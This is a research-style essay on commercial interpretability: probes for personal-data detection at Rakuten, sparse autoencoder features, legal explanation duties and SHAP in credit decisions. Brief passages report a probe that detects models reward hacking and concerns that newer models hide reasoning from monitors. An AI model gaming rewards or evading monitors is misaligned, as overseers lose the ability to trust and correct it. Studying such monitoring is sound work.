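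### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the detector the two companies built. It had to work in English and Japanese, check every message and miss as little as possible. For privacy reasons, the engineers trained it only on invented messages.

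The detector's probes read the activations of a smaller open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than those of the model that answers the customer. This "sidecar" has to process every message as well, so the monitoring adds a noticeable amount of computation. But a firm that rents its main model could do the same, since it needs access only to the sidecar. This solves much of the access problem for monitors that look for something in the text, but it doesn't help a firm that wants to know what is happening inside the rented model.

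Goodfire found that the detector was ten times cheaper than using GPT-5 Mini as a judge and 500 times cheaper than using Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. The company's customer story gives 15 times for the GPT-5 Mini comparison. The probe scored 96% on F1, a measure that counts both missed items and false alarms, while the same Llama model scored only 51% when engineers prompted it to find the personal data. The model's activations contained information that prompting did not bring out.

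A prompted 8-billion-parameter model is a weak baseline, though. Goodfire also trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, specifically for the task. DeBERTa matched the best probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item of personal data, and did better when the test gave credit for finding at least half of an item. A firm that needs one detector and has an engineer who can train a small model would have little reason to probe a model's internals.

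Goodfire more or less concedes this, saying that fine-tuning is the better choice in some contexts. Its case for probes is that a firm can keep adding them. Once the sidecar is running, adding a detector for medical details or threats costs very little more and leaves the existing detectors unchanged, while a fine-tuned model needs retraining, which could make it worse at what it already does well. The argument is sensible for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but the Rakuten project doesn't test it because it involved only four kinds of personal data.

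### Sparse autoencoders or raw activations

Rakuten's detector is also unusual because the engineers trained its classifier on features from a sparse autoencoder rather than on raw activations. The autoencoder converts the activations into 32,768 features. Goodfire calls the detector the first known use of sparse autoencoders by a business to guard a language model.

Earlier research had suggested that training probes on sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations was not worth the effort. According to Goodfire, Google DeepMind's team found that probes trained on features did worse than ordinary probes on data unlike their training examples. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results. A separate study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that features did not usually improve on raw activations.

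At Rakuten, the features did best where the earlier results would have predicted trouble. All the probes learned from invented messages, and those that used features lost much less accuracy on real ones. They also coped better when the engineers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. Goodfire says the result surprised its own researchers, and offers several possible reasons:

- The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the changes in earlier tests.
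- Most earlier autoencoders had dictionaries 32 times as long as the list of activations, and this one was only eight times as long. Very large dictionaries tend to split one concept among many narrow features, which is a handicap when training examples are few.
- The detector had to label each token, while Google DeepMind's team classified whole prompts.
- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

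The last reason has some direct support, because the advantage disappeared when the engineers trained and tested on English alone. The result is therefore less relevant to an English-speaking firm. Goodfire had an interest in the outcome, although it did publish a comparison in which its method did not beat DeBERTa.

In an interview with the AI podcast Latent Space, Goodfire's staff discussed why features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and even personal data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found something similar with individual neurons, which they selected for what the neurons appeared to represent, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

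Ready-made features are most useful when good examples are scarce. A firm with plenty of representative, labelled data should start with a probe on raw activations, which is simpler and usually at least as accurate. If privacy rules or a new language force the firm to train on data unlike the product's real inputs, features are worth testing. One deployment doesn't overturn the earlier results, and both sets of findings may be right for the conditions they covered.

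### Whether a probe explains anything

Probes have the best commercial record of any white-box tool, so it matters whether they count as interpretability. Researchers first used them to understand networks by finding out which information is represented at each layer. A monitor uses the same mathematics to flag, for example, a message that probably contains a phone number. This doesn't explain why the model will answer as it does.

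The Anthropic study of cheap classifiers gives fairly strong support to the sceptical case, although that wasn't its aim. Besides probes, Cunningham and colleagues tried retraining only the last layer of the main model as a classifier. This reused nearly all of the model's computation, cost more than a probe but far less than a separate large model, and detected harmful prompts better. Retraining a layer isn't interpretability. If it and the probe save money for the same reason, they do so by reusing work the model has already done, which has little to do with understanding the model.

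Google's best probes also suggest that a monitor can work well even if its makers can't explain how it works. These probes are themselves small neural networks, and a search program designed some of them. Late in the search, the program began adding comments about "Holographic Attention" and other ideas that the researchers found hard to understand.

A developer can make a probe more like an explanation by checking what it responds to. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) does this with a probe for models that cheat to score well on a task. The researchers found a direction in the activations by comparing averages over simple, invented code examples, then searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a map-making model that hid information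 it would need later. Neither is a code example, so the direction probably represents something like cheating in general rather than a quirk of the training set. This doesn't show how the model uses the concept, but it gives an engineer a reason to trust the probe on unfamiliar cases.

The Rakuten detector could in principle offer the same assurance, because people can read the features it relies on. Goodfire says the features are very interpretable but published no results on this, and Rakuten evidently deployed the detector because of its accuracy and cost.

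Probes are a good reason for a firm to want access to a model's activations, whether or not they count as interpretability tools. But their success is weak evidence that businesses will pay to understand their models, because a score of 0.73 doesn't help a compliance officer who must explain a decision to a customer.

### What a firm would lose without probes

Probes have passed the second step on the scale of indispensability, because they are competitive with language-model monitors on accuracy and cost much less to run. They may be approaching the third step among the largest developers. Google uses them in Gemini, Anthropic has built them into its safeguards, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. There is little evidence of routine use beyond those developers.

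Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much more a large developer would spend without probes. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year on running a model. If the original safeguard would add 23.7%, or $237 million, the cascade with a probe would cost 3.5% of that, about $8 million, and the cascade of two language models would cost 27.8%, about $66 million. These figures combine measurements on different models, so they are only a guide to the scale. Without the probe, the developer would pay perhaps $58 million more a year, close to 6% of its running costs. It would be reluctant to spend that much more, but it could still run the product.

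A small firm would lose much less. It may handle so few conversations that it can afford to have a language model read them all, and paying an engineer to build and maintain a probe could cost more than the probe saves in computing. Like a sparse autoencoder, a probe must also be retrained for each new model, though retraining a probe is far cheaper.

The case for probes would be stronger if alternatives such as reading a model's written reasoning stopped working. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry about this because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

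A phone number or a request for help with an attack appears in the text, where a language model can read it, so a probe's main advantage is its lower price. A model's unwritten reasoning, however, exists only in its activations. A developer that needs to detect something in that reasoning may find no black-box substitute for a probe, but it will also have more trouble collecting reliable examples to train the probe on.

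## What laws and supervisors require by way of explanation

The United States and the European Union require explanations of some automated decisions, but their main rules let firms produce those explanations without examining a model's internals. A legal requirement to examine internals could make banks buy interpretability tools at almost any price, whereas large developers use probes because they cost less than the alternatives.

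### Four duties with one name

"Explainability" can refer to any of four duties. A firm may have to tell a person why it made a particular decision, such as refusing them a loan. It may have to document a system's purpose, test results and known weaknesses. It may have to make sure whoever oversees the system can understand its outputs well enough to overrule them. Or it may have to let an auditor or public authority inspect its records, and sometimes the system itself.

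A firm can meet one of these duties and fail another. For example, a bank might document a model extensively and still be unable to tell an applicant why it turned her down. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule | Duty | Who owes what to whom | Status | Must the firm examine internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Reasons | A lender gives a rejected applicant specific reasons | In force | No, naming the factors is enough |
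| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Reasons | A company that makes a fully automated decision explains it to the person affected | In force | No, showing what would have changed the result may be enough |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons | A firm using a high-risk system explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected | In force on paper since 2 August 2026, but tied to postponed rules | No |
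| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Documentation | The supplier of a high-risk system gives instructions to the firms that use it | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Oversight | The supplier designs a high-risk system so that overseers can interpret its output | Postponed to the same dates | No, though overseers should consider available tools |
| EU AI Act, Article 77 | Access | Suppliers and users hand over documentation that equality and rights bodies request | In force, amended in July 2026 | No |
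| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Documentation | A developer informs authorities and the businesses that build on its model | Voluntary | No for its documentation form |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Documentation and internal review | A bank validates and records its own models | Current since April 2026, not enforceable | No, "interpretability measures" are one option |

### Reasons for a refused loan

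The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Under the act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American lender that turns someone down must send an adverse action notice with the specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, says this applies even when a lender's algorithms are too complex for it to identify those reasons accurately. The law firm Cooley concluded in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) that a lender may break the law simply by using a model whose refusals it can't explain.

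CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular among the documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau gave general reasons for the withdrawals. It wanted to drop guidance that went further than the statutes, and to reissue lawful guidance only where this would reduce the burden of compliance. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), an entry in the National Consumer Law Center's online library, directs readers to a paper on the "continued vitality" of all 67 withdrawn documents.

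The consumer lawyers have a point. Lenders still owe specific reasons, because a regulator can't repeal a statute by withdrawing a circular. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau reads the law, and the withdrawal suggests that the bureau is less likely to pursue a lender that gives poor reasons. A compliance department will take both into account when deciding how much to spend on explanations.

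The standard has never been very demanding. The official commentary on Regulation B has long required lenders to describe accurately the factors they actually considered, but they need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason, for example. The lender therefore has to know which inputs led to the refusal, and can use feature attribution to find them if the method is accurate. It doesn't have to know what the model did with those inputs, which is what most white-box tools would show.

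The Act also covers only creditors. The bureau noted in the Federal Register (2024) that a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a notice from anyone who takes adverse action based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

European law gives people a broader right to an explanation. The leading case concerns a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, who wanted to know why an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused her a contract worth €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet that found her not creditworthy.

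Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone. If such a decision is allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply that information, and the company replied that its method was a trade secret. It told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it showed her a score that indicated very good credit standing, although the real assessment had led to her being turned down. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges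 within which different data were given the same value. He also thought she should get a year's worth of scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check her own.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation, but a different kind from the one the expert had in mind. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't meet that requirement, because most people couldn't understand it. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court added that the Vienna judges could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

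Such a statement is called a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one without examining the model's internal workings. It changes the applicant's income or debts, runs the model again and records when a refusal becomes an acceptance. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, gives the example of telling a borrower that a mortgage would have been approved if average debt had been 15% lower. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the lower figure. But several changes might have reversed the same refusal, and the company chooses which to report. The statement about debt could be true even if the model also marked the borrower down for a postcode closely linked to ethnicity.

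The judgment weakens the case for selling white-box tools to credit bureaus, because a full account of a model's internals would look a lot like the step-by-step description that the court rejected. The words "actually applied" help the sellers a little, because they require an explanation to be faithful to what the model did, not merely plausible. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the favorable one it disclosed, the company has to explain the difference.

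Trade secrets don't override the right either. A company that wants to protect its method must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Either could demand far more than a customer would, and the GDPR entitles the authority to all the information it needs for its work. A company that can't explain its own model to an expert may find it harder to satisfy the authority or court than to satisfy a customer by letter.

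The right applies only to fully automated decisions, but the court has interpreted that term broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. Companies that sell such scores therefore can't rely on their customers to explain them.

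### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 13* requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the firms that use them to interpret their output. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. The instructions must describe any technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system has no such means could argue that it has nothing to describe.

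The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", and to override the output or stop the system. This is the closest the Act's high-risk rules come to interpretability tools, but they mention the tools only as an example of what to consider and don't specify which tools or how good they must be.

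Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives a person seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the firm that made it for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, so it matters most when an employee made the decision with an AI system's help and the GDPR right is unavailable. In such cases, the employee's own reasons might make up much of the explanation.

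Few of these duties have any practical effect yet. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that firms needed were not ready. Under the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), the two articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

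artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's original starting date as 2 August 2026, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. A rejected borrower who invoked Article 86 today would probably be told that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

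The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market at the new date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supplier that first sells a credit-scoring system to lenders in November 2027 could therefore still sell identical copies in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A lender using that system would still have to answer requests under the GDPR, which the AI Act does not change.

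Outsiders, too, get access mainly to documents. The amended Article 77 lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the regulator that supervises the AI market. As adopted in 2024, the Act allowed that regulator to see source code only after tests and documents had proved insufficient. Independent certifiers could ask for the trained model and its parameters on similar terms. This is the closest the Act comes to compulsory white-box inspection, but among the uses the Act itself lists, only biometric systems currently involve a certifier. The supplier of a credit-scoring system, for example, does its own assessment. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have routine access to internals, and the Act provides very little of it.

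### Rules for the developers of large models

A bank that rents a language model can explain only as much about it as the developer lets it see. The transparency chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models includes a form that sets out what developers should share. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this partly compensates for banks' dependence on outside suppliers. The form covers facts such as a model's architecture, size and training data, but these don't explain why the model gave a particular answer.

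Signing the code is voluntary. The July 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because signing one doesn't create a legal presumption that the developer complies with the Act. But developers can still rely on a code that the EU has assessed as adequate to show how they meet their obligations.

Amodei wanted disclosure laws to cover companies' use of interpretability, and mentioned that Anthropic had suggested California move toward disclosure of safety practices. In September 2025, the state passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework covering subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. The required subjects don't include interpretability, though a developer may write about it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach.

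The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further on access by letting the Department of Energy request a model's weights for government testing. Congress has not passed it, and even if it did, officials could run the tests with black-box methods.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks work under a second set of expectations, which protect the bank more than its customers. For 15 years the main American document was SR 11-7, a 2011 guide to model risk management. Its principle was that someone competent and independent should be able to challenge a model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that business staff who used a model were also expected to question its assumptions when the results made no sense.

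The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. Two other federal regulators issued the same text, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced it to national banks. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps the idea of independent challenge. It also says that a bank checking whether a model's design is sound may find "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical than examining the theory behind the model.

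Vendors could use that phrase in their marketing, but it doesn't oblige anyone to buy interpretability tools. The guidance lists interpretability as one option and benchmarking, a black-box method, as another. It doesn't define an interpretability measure, so a bank could presumably count a feature attribution report as one. The guidance also isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, although examiners can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

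The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must decide for themselves how to control those systems. This matters a good deal for the market because researchers developed sparse autoencoders, steering and circuit tracing largely for language models. Although the guidance mentions interpretability measures, it doesn't cover the models for which banks would need the newest ones. It covers conventional credit models with a few dozen named inputs, for which feature attribution is the obvious choice.

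The regulators accept that a bank may never see the code, data or methodology of a model it buys from a vendor, but they still expect the bank to understand the model's design and keep checking its results. In a 2024 survey by British regulators that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the responding financial firms only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

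*Managing explanations* is the fullest account of how supervisors elsewhere view explanation. It distinguishes explainability (why a model produced an output) from interpretability (how its inner workings led to that output). By those definitions, most of the duties described so far concern explainability. The terms are not settled, though, and NIST, America's standards institute, uses them roughly the other way round.

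Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found few national guidelines on model risk, only a couple of which mention explainability explicitly. The rest imply it, since staff can hardly document a model's logic or challenge its assumptions without some grasp of how it works. The paper points out that supervisors expect the closest scrutiny of the riskiest models, and complexity makes a model riskier, so the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. CDBF, a Geneva centre for banking law, concludes in its commentary that the rules, applied strictly, in effect prohibit the most advanced models.

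The paper proposes relaxing the rules in some cases. A supervisor could let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanations, as long as it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent tests that the model's outputs stay consistent, human oversight, and automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme conditions. For models that help determine how much capital a bank must hold, the paper suggests tighter limits, such as allowing them only for certain kinds of risk.

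Most of these safeguards rely on monitoring the model's behavior, so a bank wouldn't need white-box tools to comply with them. The waivers might still create some demand for such tools. A waiver would be available only where the gap in explainability is small, and a tool that narrowed the gap could make a model eligible.

### Does the law keep opaque models out of mortgages?

Amodei's April 2025 essay gave mortgage assessment as an example of a job closed to AI for legal reasons. The law does require lenders to give reasons for refusals, and until the consumer bureau withdrew its circular a few weeks after the essay appeared, its official view was that using a complex model did not excuse them. But neither American nor European law bans a model for being opaque. A lender may use a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the lender can accurately identify the factors behind each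 refusal.

How hard it is to explain a credit decision depends on the model's inputs. Suppose a lender's network takes 40 named variables. The lender can vary them one at a time or in groups, find that existing debts and a missed payment pulled the score below the cut-off, and list both in the notice. It has to check that its method finds the right factors, but it can do all this without examining the network's activations.

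Suppose instead that the lender gives a language model the entire file, including bank statements, letters and the surveyor's report, and asks it to decide. The lender then has no list of 40 variables to vary. The model can write out reasons, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these may not reflect how it reached its conclusion. A language model's output is also partly random, so the same file might produce a different decision on a second run. Amodei's claim is close to the truth in this case, because the lender would struggle to show that the reasons in its notice were the real ones.

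The lender can avoid the problem fairly simply, though, by using the language model to extract income, debts and payment history from the file and letting a scorecard make the decision. The reasons then come from the scorecard, and staff can check the extracted figures against the documents. The lender gives up any extra accuracy it would have gained by letting the language model judge the whole file. A tool that made those judgements explainable would be worth roughly as much to a mortgage lender as that extra accuracy, which may be a lot or almost nothing.

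The United Arab Emirates has the rule that best fits the phrase "legal blocker". According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, its central bank's standards don't allow a firm to treat another company's model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Read literally, this would exclude every rented language model, and no current interpretability tool could change that.

Elsewhere, caution holds banks back more than the law does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand, and banks know this. Some have gone ahead anyway, including the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which has used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold against credit risk. This is one of the most closely supervised uses of a model in banking.

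### Whether vague standards will tighten

Firms can currently satisfy most of these rules by giving reasons and keeping records. Supporters of interpretability can reasonably reply that the wording leaves room for interpretation. A system must be "sufficiently transparent", an explanation "meaningful" and the degree of transparency "appropriate". The standard could rise as tools improve, without any change to the law. If a cheap and reliable way of tracing a model's decisions existed in 2030, a regulator might well ask why a lender hadn't used it.

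Article 14 of the AI Act best supports this argument because it refers to the tools "available", and what is available changes with the state of the technology. The background text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* goes further than Article 13 by calling for firms that use a high-risk system to understand how it works. EU lawmakers are also willing to tie duties to technical progress. The July 2026 regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and whether a supplier's safeguards are adequate depends partly on whether they match the state of the art. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests that the oversight rules may also push developers to work on making their models understandable.

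So far, the rules have mostly loosened. Between May 2025 and July 2026, the American consumer regulator withdrew its circular, bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with guidance they say they won't enforce, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The Bank for International Settlements paper proposes waivers. The court in CK's case took the one clear step towards stricter duties, and it pointed companies to a black-box method.

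If standards tighten, feature attribution will probably benefit before white-box tools. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise 2025 advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that insurers might deploy complex AI systems only together with explainability tools, and names Shapley values (the basis of SHAP) and LIME. Where such tools have serious limitations, the advice suggests considering a simpler model instead. A supervisor who followed it would recommend a simpler model, as Rudin does, before a sparse autoencoder.

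The technical standards that European firms are waiting for could still change this, because they will define "sufficiently transparent" more precisely. But regulators can enforce only requirements that their own staff can assess. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call the necessary training "no trivial task", and cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time. An examiner who received a circuit-tracing graph with hundreds of nodes would have little chance of telling whether it was right.

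## How financial firms use feature attribution, and whether it can be trusted

Feature attribution has been in commercial use longer than any other interpretability tool, so its record in finance is a good guide to what happens when firms adopt such tools. Banks and insurers adopted it quickly because it gives them explanations to put in refusal notices and model documentation. But researchers have found good reasons to doubt that these explanations are accurate.

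### One refused loan

SHAP, the best-known method, is based on an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. In a credit model the input variables are the team, and they divide the gap between an applicant's score and the score of a reference applicant. The share of variable *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

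Here *N* is the set of all *n* variables, and *v(S)* is the score of someone with the applicant's values for the variables in *S* and the reference values for the rest. The last bracket is the change in score when variable *i* switches from its reference value to the applicant's. The fraction weights each change by how often it would occur if the variables switched one at a time in random order.

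Suppose a lender calculates a score as 800 − 600 × (debts ÷ income) and refuses anyone who scores below 600. An applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $18,000 scores 440. Income and debts interact in this score, since an extra $1,000 of debt would lower her score by 20 points but would lower the score of someone who earns $60,000 by only 10.

The lender first compares her with a typical applicant, who earns $60,000, owes $12,000 and scores 680. If the lender starts with the typical applicant's figures and swaps in her income first, the score falls by 120 points, and swapping in her debts then lowers it by another 120. If the lender swaps in her debts first, they lower the score by only 60 points, and her income then lowers it by 180. Nothing in the model makes one order more correct than the other, so the formula averages each factor's effect over both orders. Income gets −150 and debts get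 −90, which together account for the 240-point gap.

Now the lender compares her with a typical applicant who only just passed.

| | All applicants | Applicants who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference income and debts | $60,000 and $12,000 | $40,000 and $12,000 |
| Reference score | 680 | 620 |
| Score with her income and the reference debts | 560 | 560 |
| Score with her debts and the reference income | 620 | 530 |
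| Her actual score | 440 | 440 |
| Shapley value of income | −150 | −75 |
| Shapley value of debts | −90 | −105 |

The applicant's main problem is her income in one comparison and her debts in the other. Both calculations are correct, but she won't learn from the notice she receives which comparison the lender used. The official commentary on Regulation B has long accepted both for credit scorecards.

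The interaction also makes the split less meaningful. In the comparison with all applicants, her income alone accounts for 120 points and her debts alone for 60. The other 60 arise only because she has both problems. The formula gives half to each variable by convention, so the equal split reveals nothing about the model. The lender could avoid dividing these points by treating the ratio of debts to income as one factor, and the sample notice in Regulation B includes "excessive obligations in relation to income". But staff would need to know that the two variables interact, which an ordinary list of Shapley values doesn't show.

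Real credit models are harder to explain than this one. With 40 variables there are about a trillion subsets, so software has to sample them or use a shortcut. It usually averages over many reference applicants instead of using one typical person. Mixing one person's values with another's also creates applicants who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years at the same address. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's score for them could be almost anything.

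### How many firms use it

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters already used AI. Of those, 81% used some kind of explainability method, and more than half used at least three. The most common method was feature importance, a general ranking of the variables that matter most to a model, used by 72% of the firms with AI. Shapley values came next at 64%, or roughly 57 firms.

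These are percentages of firms, not models, so a bank that ran SHAP on one credit model and not on forty others would presumably count as a user.

This survey also found that 46% of firms using AI or planning to use it only partly understood it, while 34% reported complete understanding. The questions on methods and on understanding cover slightly different groups, but that can't account for the difference between the 81% with an explainability method and the 34% with complete understanding.

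Bought-in models, which the firms mostly blamed, have since become more common. The regulators published a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) gives the new adoption figure. Outside suppliers' AI is now in 53% of the systems that firms rate as most material, or as having the greatest effect on their business, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). The 2024 figures imply a share of about a third. SHAP can still explain a bought-in model if the supplier lets the bank run it thousands of times and discloses what the inputs are.

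Attribution became so common partly because of the kinds of model firms use. In 2024 gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, made up 32% of AI uses in the British survey. Transformers, the design behind language models, made up 10%. A fast algorithm calculates exact Shapley values for tree models, so a bank with a boosted credit model can get its attributions with little computation.

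Although feature attribution is available, financial firms, regulators and vendors still ranked lack of explainability among the top risks in a global survey, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*.

### From a list of numbers to a letter

To write a refusal notice, a lender calculates a Shapley value for every variable in the application. It discards the variables that helped the applicant and ranks the others by how many points they took off the applicant's score. It then looks up each one in a table of reasons that staff wrote in advance. For example, a variable for card balances divided by credit limits becomes something like "too much of your available credit is in use". The notice usually gives no more than four reasons, since the commentary on Regulation B suggests that a longer list is unlikely to help the applicant.

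The table of reasons leaves the lender a lot of discretion. Suppose three measures of card use lowered a score by 40, 35 and 30 points, and income lowered it by 60. If the lender ranks the variables separately, income comes first on the notice. If it adds the card measures together, as Shapley values allow, card use comes first with 105 points.

Model validators, the bank staff who check models independently of the people who built them, average the size of each variable's Shapley values over thousands of applicants to see which variables the model relies on. They question any result an experienced credit officer would find odd. They also plot each variable's Shapley values against the variable. If the plot shows that more missed payments raise an applicant's score, something is probably wrong with the data. Repeating the analysis every month can show that a variable has suddenly become more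 important, perhaps because a data feed broke or a different kind of customer started to apply.

*Beyond the Black Box*, by Barclays analysts Tatsat and Shater (2025), lists the methods that suit each task in finance. For credit scoring it pairs two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, with decision trees, simple rules and counterfactual analysis, and for fraud detection it pairs SHAP with tests of how the model reacts to altered inputs. British supervisors covered explainability in sessions with chief risk officers on how to apply model risk principles, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

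A misleading attribution does less harm to a validator than to an applicant, who has only the letter to go on. A validator who sees a strange ranking can change the variable and rerun the model to see what happens.

### Tests of faithfulness

If attribution methods all measured what caused a prediction, they would mostly agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues tested whether they do. The researchers applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables about people, German credit records and the COMPAS data on reoffending. The researchers compared which variables each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each variable pushed the prediction up or down. The methods often disagreed, more about text than about tables.

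The researchers also interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often ran into such disagreements at work. When explanations conflicted, practitioners tended to use rules of thumb. Some trusted the method with the better-known theory, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is a bad habit for a bank, because a validator who always picks the explanation that looks sensible won't find out when the model is doing something strange.

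Disagreement between methods doesn't show which one is wrong, or even that any of them is. Methods sometimes disagree because they answer different questions, as the two comparisons did for the refused applicant. A better test is to try the methods on models with a known fault.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran such a test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data only by accident. The researchers created some by adding a text tag, a stripe or a blur to one class of images in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They confirmed that the resulting models relied on these marks, then found that explanations mostly would not alert a person who didn't know what to look for. The methods did worst with the blur, which has no obvious location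 for an explanation to highlight. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a mark in models that did not rely on it.

These were image models, and a lender has the advantage that its variables have names. If a credit model relies heavily on a branch code, the code will appear near the top of the list. But a model can also misuse a variable that is reasonable to include. Suppose one branch always rounded incomes to the nearest thousand, and many of its loans later went bad. A flexible model could learn to give lower scores to applicants with round incomes. The attribution would show that income mattered, which any validator would expect.

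A lender that wanted to hide what its model relies on could also manipulate the explanations deliberately.

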